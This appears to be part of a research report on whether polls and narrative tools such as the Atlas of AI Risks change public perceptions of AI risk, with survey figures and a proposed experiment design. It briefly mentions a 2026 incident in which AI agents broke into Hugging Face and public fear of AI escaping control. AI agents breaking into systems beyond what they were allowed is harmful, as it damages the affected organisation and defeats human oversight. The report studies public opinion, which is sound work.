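The polls are inconclusive. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But YouGov reported in the headline of its own September poll that concerns were rising quickly.

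The difference between the questions may explain the conflict. Someone can see the break-in as a warning about what AI systems might do later without expecting trouble from a chatbot at work. A better test would be to ask people, in the same words before and after July, how worried they are about agents that act on their own. No pollster appears to have published that comparison. Chance alone can also produce a difference of up to four points between two polls of about 1,000 people each.

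Polls taken after the incident show a worried public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted to slow development but not stop it. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought so in October. Another October poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Each poll measured opinion only once, so none can show that worry rose.

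The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 52% of people were more worried about humans who use AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. This is surprising if people saw the break-in mainly as a sign that AI was escaping control. They may not have heard of it or may have blamed the company. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

When opinion and news do move together, the cause is hard to isolate. *Apocalypse now or later?* (Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori, 2024) found that Italians' perceptions of the risk of nuclear war mirrored the amount and emotional tone of news coverage. Newspapers may have made readers more afraid, or newspapers and readers may both have responded to the same events. Pew's surveys on AI have a similar problem. The one large rise in concern they recorded, in 2023, coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, when people were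 both encountering a new product and reading warnings about it.

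## Can a narrative atlas change people's ratings of AI?

In most of the story experiments, each person read about one case or a handful of headlines. A narrative atlas leads readers through many cases and then lets them explore. The main example for AI is the Atlas of AI Risks, which Edyta Bogucka, Sanja Šćepanović and Daniele Quercia built at Nokia Bell Labs. They report in *Atlas of AI Risks* that people found it easier to use than a dashboard and better at explaining both risks and benefits. They didn't ask people how risky AI seemed, so it is still unknown whether the atlas changes that.

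### A map of 138 uses

The first version covers only facial recognition and shows 138 uses of it as dots on a screen. A program places uses with similarly worded descriptions close together. A dot's position therefore doesn't depend on likelihood or severity, which determine the positions on an expected-harm map.

Readers first go through a story in five parts:

1. The story explains how facial recognition works and introduces the dots.
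2. It highlights everyday uses, such as unlocking a phone, which make up nearly half of the dots.
3. The dots move into three groups, for unacceptable, high and low risk.
4. Colours pick out what the uses in each group have in common, and readers learn that even uses the law permits can do harm.
5. Readers get the whole map to explore, with a search box, filters and a counter of the uses they have opened.

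Designers call this structure a martini glass because the author controls the order at first, in the narrow stem, and the reader controls it afterwards, in the wide bowl. Pointing at a dot brings up a line drawing, a short description and a risk level. Clicking it opens a card that lists the use's benefits, its risks and possible ways to reduce those risks. Checkboxes mark whom each benefit and risk affects.

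The risk levels come from the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others with varying strictness. Ten of the 138 uses are unacceptable under the Act, 66 are high-risk and 62 are low-risk or limited-risk. These are legal categories, and no card gives a probability.

The designers hoped the dots would also help people grasp the overall probability of risk, but that seems unlikely. The list has three uses from each of 46 areas of life, so unlocking a phone, which many people do dozens of times a day, takes up as much space as tracking poachers. A reader can therefore learn very little about the chance of harm from the fact that 55% of the dots are in the top two risk groups.

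### Who supplied the design and the content

The design of the atlas began with 40 Americans interested in technology. They wrote e-mails asking regulators to ban some uses of facial recognition or adopt them more widely, and then said how a tool should present the risks of 30 uses. Finally, they chose between a dashboard for free exploration, an infographic that told a story and a simulator with drop-down menus. The infographic won with 22 votes, mainly because it broke the information into manageable pieces and held people's attention. Some participants worried that a story would stop them exploring on their own, or would be biased if it dwelt on either risks or benefits.

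The researchers had also hoped to take the content from these e-mails, but 40 people came up with only 22 workable uses, 18 risks, 8 benefits and 9 mitigations. They thought mostly of the police, borders and security, and hardly mentioned technical failures. Only three of their 22 uses were clearly low-risk.

The researchers therefore used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. They prompted it for the uses, then for the risks of each use, judged against the AI Act, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' development goals. They used further prompts to generate benefits and mitigations, and an image model to generate the pictures.

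Eight raters, each an author of the paper or a colleague at the company, checked the lists and judged 93% of the risks, 95% of the mitigations and 82% of the benefits correct. Raters who checked the same items agreed only weakly, scoring .25 for risks, .23 for mitigations and .47 for benefits on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Such scores tend to be low when raters approve nearly everything, so they aren't evidence that the content is bad, but they make the high percentages less reassuring.

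Switching from the participants' list of uses to GPT-4's raised the share of low-risk uses from 14% to 45%. Someone who associates facial recognition with police surveillance will find many dots for harmless uses in the Atlas, and may well come away thinking the technology is less risky on average, even if the cards about the police are alarming.

### Versions built from real incidents

Later versions of the Atlas cover AI more broadly and are based on harm that has already happened. For the largest version, the researchers used GPT-4 to turn 649 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news about harm from AI, into 379 uses. They merged similar reports, so 53 incidents with self-driving taxis and delivery vehicles became one dot. This keeps the map readable but removes the only indication in the database of how often such incidents happen.

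*The Atlas of AI Incidents in Mobile Computing* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller version with 54 uses of AI on phones and other mobile devices, of which 29 are low-risk, 16 high-risk and 9 unacceptable. Its story has four parts, and in the last, readers can explore uses that the law treats as low-risk. One of these is the algorithm that picks videos for TikTok users, which the database links to disinformation about the war in Ukraine. The researchers report no test of this version with users.

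The larger version uses real incidents, but GPT-4 wrote the risks, benefits and mitigations on the cards. *RiskLens* (2026) presents a newer incident-based tool, which 21 experienced AI users tried, and recommends that such tools visibly separate documented events from generated possibilities. This separation could also affect ratings, since readers who mistake an imagined harm for a reported one may overestimate how likely it is.

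The reports also date from March 2024 or earlier, more than two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. An atlas of recorded incidents will always contain more about scams and biased software than about AI that escapes control. If the results of the experiments with catastrophe headlines carry over, an atlas of everyday incidents might raise ratings of the harms it covers without changing ratings of runaway AI.

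### What the evaluation found

The researchers tested the facial recognition version on a sample of 140 Americans that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Half used the Atlas and half used a dashboard modelled on the AI Incident Database's own map, which also groups similar uses and lets people click and filter. Participants first wrote an e-mail asking policymakers to stop some uses of facial recognition and approve others. They then explored their tool, wrote a second e-mail and answered questions about the tool.

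Of those who used the Atlas, 53% agreed that it had helped them understand both the risks and the benefits of facial recognition, compared with 32% of those who used the dashboard. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of 70 is

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47/70 + 0.32 × 0.68/70) ≈ 0.16

The gap is 21 points, though the true advantage could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Still, nearly half of the Atlas group did not agree that the Atlas had helped them with both.

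On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the Atlas averaged 68 and the dashboard 50. The 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points if the standard deviation was around 20, as in a later study by the same team. The Atlas also scored higher for appearance.

The cause of these differences is less clear. The question about risks and benefits suited the Atlas, whose cards list both, while the researchers acknowledge that the dashboard wasn't designed to balance them. The Atlas also had pictures, plainer language, risk levels and a guided story, and it ends with a dashboard of its own. The story may have helped, or a good set of cards may have been enough without it.

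People also spent longer with the Atlas, which the researchers count as a sign of engagement. When the same team later tested a one-page card against a long report, they counted less time as a sign of efficiency. Time spent is weak evidence for a tool if either more or less of it can count as success.

In their written comments, people praised the Atlas for simplifying the information and giving many examples. But 20 participants who already had strong opinions about facial recognition said it didn't help them with the e-mail, and 19 wanted more detail about each use. If all 20 were in the Atlas group, as seems likely, they made up more than a quarter of it. This fits the other evidence that people with firm views change them least, though the comments were about how useful the Atlas was for writing an e-mail, not whether it changed anyone's opinion.

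### What nobody measured

The researchers did not ask participants how risky they found facial recognition or AI in general, and they used no scales for dread or unknown risk. They also did not follow up later to see whether opinions had lasted. Participants wrote e-mails before and after using the tool, and comparing these might have shown whether they wanted to stop more or fewer uses afterward, but the researchers report no such comparison.

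Comparing the Atlas with the dashboard also didn't test stories against expected harm, because the dashboard had no axes for likelihood or severity. Both groups saw maps of uses arranged by similarity. The Atlas's lead over the dashboard therefore doesn't show that a narrative atlas informs or persuades people better than the MIT charts, which rank risks by experts' estimates.

Later studies of similar tools have the same gap. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a one-page card on 235 Americans, including 105 members of the public. The card sets out the risks and benefits of a single AI system. Each person wrote one e-mail after reading a card and another after reading a full report on a different system. Two researchers scored the e-mails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. The table gives the results for members of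 the public.

| Measure | Card | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of e-mail (1–5) | 2.92 | 1.91 |
| Time taken | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Usability (0–100) | 63 | 49 |
| Share who preferred it | 70% | 30% |

The card helped people argue their case. Participants chose whether to support or oppose the system, but the study did not measure how risky they thought it was.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. Its 330 American participants rated their fear of AI and their hope for it from 0 to 10, then explored a gallery with the views of 100 prominent people in AI. Fear of AI getting out of control stood out among the public, while the prominent people talked more about regulation. At the end, participants rated the platform but did not repeat the fear and hope ratings, so the study did not measure whether the gallery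 changed them. Even repeated ratings would have been hard to interpret without a comparison group.

### How the design could affect dread and unknown risk

Without measurements, we can still use the two factors to form hypotheses about what an atlas might do. Everything in the table is inferred from research on other hazards or from the atlas's design.

| Feature of the Atlas | Possible effect | Reason for doubt |
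|---|---|---|
| Everyday examples | Lower unknown risk, because the technology seems familiar and old | A third of the uses are still in development or unlikely ever to work |
| Mitigations | Lower dread, because somebody can control the harm | Companies and governments would have to carry out most of them, and readers may not trust them to |
| Concrete cards with pictures | Higher dread, because harm is easier to imagine | The line drawings are plain, and vivid stories about AI raised concern only slightly |
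| Lists of benefits | Lower perceived risk, as happened when people read about the benefits of nuclear power | Readers may skip benefits or take them for advertising |
| Checkboxes for who gains and who suffers | Higher dread, if the risks fall on people who gain nothing | Many uses benefit the same people they endanger |
| Message that even permitted uses can do harm | Higher dread and unknown risk, because the law seems not to have the technology under control | Many people may already believe this |

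Some of these effects would pull against each other. Suppose the concrete cards raise dread by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, the mitigations lower it by 0.3, and the everyday examples lower unknown risk by 0.5. Suppose also that perceived risk rises by half a point for every point of dread and doesn't respond to unknown risk. The Italian workers' ratings of generative AI were roughly like this, as they followed dread moderately and unknown risk hardly at all. The change in perceived risk is then

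0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.05

Readers of the atlas came to see AI as more familiar, more frightening and easier to control, but a researcher who measured only perceived risk would have found no effect.

Changes in ratings can also cancel out between uses of a technology. Readers might become calmer about unlocking phones and more worried about police cameras, leaving their rating of "facial recognition" the same. An evaluation therefore needs separate ratings for each risk, as well as separate scales.

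The designers of the *Atlas of AI Risks* aimed for balance, and a balanced tool may be meant to leave the average rating unchanged. But their entry for a data visualisation award presents the atlas as a tool that helps people question AI and resist its spread. People who want to resist AI presumably see some risk in it, so the two aims may sometimes conflict.

### Visual stories on other subjects

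Researchers have measured people's opinions before and after showing them visual stories about other public issues. *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023) reviews such work and notes that the evidence on attitudes is more mixed than the evidence on beliefs about the data.

The closest parallel to the Atlas is the immigration study in *Structure and Empathy in Visual Data Storytelling*, which compared two kinds of visual story with a map that people explored freely. One group followed the structured story for five minutes and then explored the same map for three, much as readers of the Atlas do.

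In the first experiment, people answered questions about immigration before and after a story. Both kinds of story reduced the sense that immigration was a threat, but by less than 2% of the scale. In the second experiment, people answered only afterwards, and those who had followed the structured story rated immigration as about 10% more threatening than the other groups did. The researchers had expected the story to make people more positive. They suspect it may have drawn too much attention to migration from eastern Europe.

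Two nearly identical experiments had opposite results for a guided story. People who have just stated an opinion may stick to it, which would shrink the effect in the first experiment. In the second, the groups' earlier opinions are unknown. Any test of an atlas of AI risks will face the same problem, and the choice of cases could matter more than whether they are presented as a story.

Opinions moved further in *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative*, an experiment on opioid addiction by Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda. They showed 160 Americans interactive slides written to correct misconceptions, such as the idea that treatment centres attract crime. Participants answered 16 questions before and after, and all four versions of the slides moved attitudes towards the message. With charts, the average shift was 6.1 points across the 16 questions, or about 0.4 points per question on a five-point scale.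 Charts moved people about 0.31 standard deviations more than the same figures in text, but the plausible range was 0 to 0.63.

Every participant saw some version of the slides, so part of the shift in ratings may come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing the purpose of the study. The slides also argued for one side, so an atlas that lists benefits next to risks would probably shift ratings less.

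The most recent experiment shows that a story can change people's feelings without changing their opinions. In *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text*, Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2026) showed 800 Americans the same bar charts of deaths in mass shootings. Some saw a title with the total number of deaths. Others saw that title and a label marking the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The rest saw the same label with a title about the 19 children who died there.

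| Title of the charts | Change in mood (nine-point scale) | Support for stricter gun laws afterwards (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | −1.28 | 4.06 |
| Total deaths, with Uvalde labelled | −1.21 | 4.06 |
| The children of Uvalde | −1.77 | 4.11 |

The title about the children made people feel clearly worse, but the differences in support for stricter laws were no larger than chance would produce. People whose mood fell further became slightly more supportive. Multiplying the extra fall in mood (0.34) by the slope of this relation (0.04) gives a rise in support of about 0.014 points on a five-point scale, far too small to matter after one viewing. Support was already above 4 out of 5, so it had little room to rise.

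Opinions about AI may be less settled than opinions about guns, and so easier to change. The title about the children also made readers think the charts favoured gun control, though the data were the same. An atlas that opens with a shocking AI incident might likewise look like campaigning, and some readers would discount it.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A fair test needs at least four groups, each spending the same amount of time with its material, for example eight minutes. The material for the first three groups would cover the same AI risks, because otherwise a difference in ratings could come from the topics rather than the format.

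| Group | Material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative atlas | A guided story, then free exploration of the cards | The tool under test |
| Cards only | The same cards and map, with free exploration throughout | Shows whether the guided story adds anything |
| Expected-harm map | The same risks by likelihood and severity | Shows whether concrete cases work differently from estimates |
| Control | An interactive map on an unrelated subject | Shows how far ratings drift when people simply answer twice |

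Participants would rate about six risks that differ widely in dread, such as scams, biased hiring, police use of facial recognition, job losses, AI-designed weapons and AI that pursues its own goals. The materials should omit one of the six. If ratings of that risk rose as much as ratings of the other five, the atlas would have changed people's general mood about AI and taught them little about particular risks.

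For each risk, the questions would cover perceived risk, likelihood and benefit, along with the full scales for dread and unknown risk, including the catastrophic potential and unfairness that the Italian survey left out. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) offers another measure, a questionnaire about public awareness of AI risks that uses scenarios based on reported incidents. It would also be worth asking people how sure they are, because an atlas might make them surer of a rating without changing it. In the survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident (a correlation of .29).

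Participants would answer the questions before using the material, immediately afterwards and a month later. Because the results on immigration conflict, half of each group should skip the first round. If the atlas had the same effect on both halves, the early questions would not be distorting the answers.

The number of people depends on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. For a comparison between two groups, the usual formula is

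n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where n is the number of people per group and d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. The table translates d into points on a seven-point scale, using the standard deviation of 1.55 from the Italian workers' risk ratings of generative AI.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Effect in points | People per group | Total for four groups |
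|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.73 | 70 | 280 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 390 | 1,560 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1,570 | 6,280 |

The first row shows the size of the Atlas evaluation, which had 70 people per group. Even if it had measured perceived risk, it could have reliably detected only an effect of about 0.47 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most effects of stories and charts on attitudes. An effect of 0.2 is a more realistic target. To detect it in a follow-up a month later, researchers would have to start with about 520 people per group, or 2,080 in all, if a quarter dropped out before then.

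Ratings collected before the experiment can reduce these sample sizes, because they account for much of the difference between people. If earlier and later ratings correlate at .7, the study needs about half as many people, or roughly 200 per group for an effect of 0.2. This reduction applies only to people who answer the first round, so the half that skips it increases the number of people needed.

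Testing whether the atlas works better on people without firm opinions would take many more participants. If half the sample were undecided, the researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the atlas's effect on undecided people and its effect on everyone else, four times as many as for an overall effect of the same size.

The main experiment could also miss effects that cancel out. The shift of 0.05 points in the invented example is about 0.03 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 15,000 people per group. Varying the features separately would take fewer participants. Researchers could make four versions of the cards, with or without mitigations and with or without a detailed account of one victim, and show each to about 195 people. Each feature could then be tested by comparing 390 people who saw it with 390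 who didn't, so about 780 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for either one. If mitigations lower dread and victims' stories raise it, this design could detect both effects even if cards with both features left the average rating unchanged.
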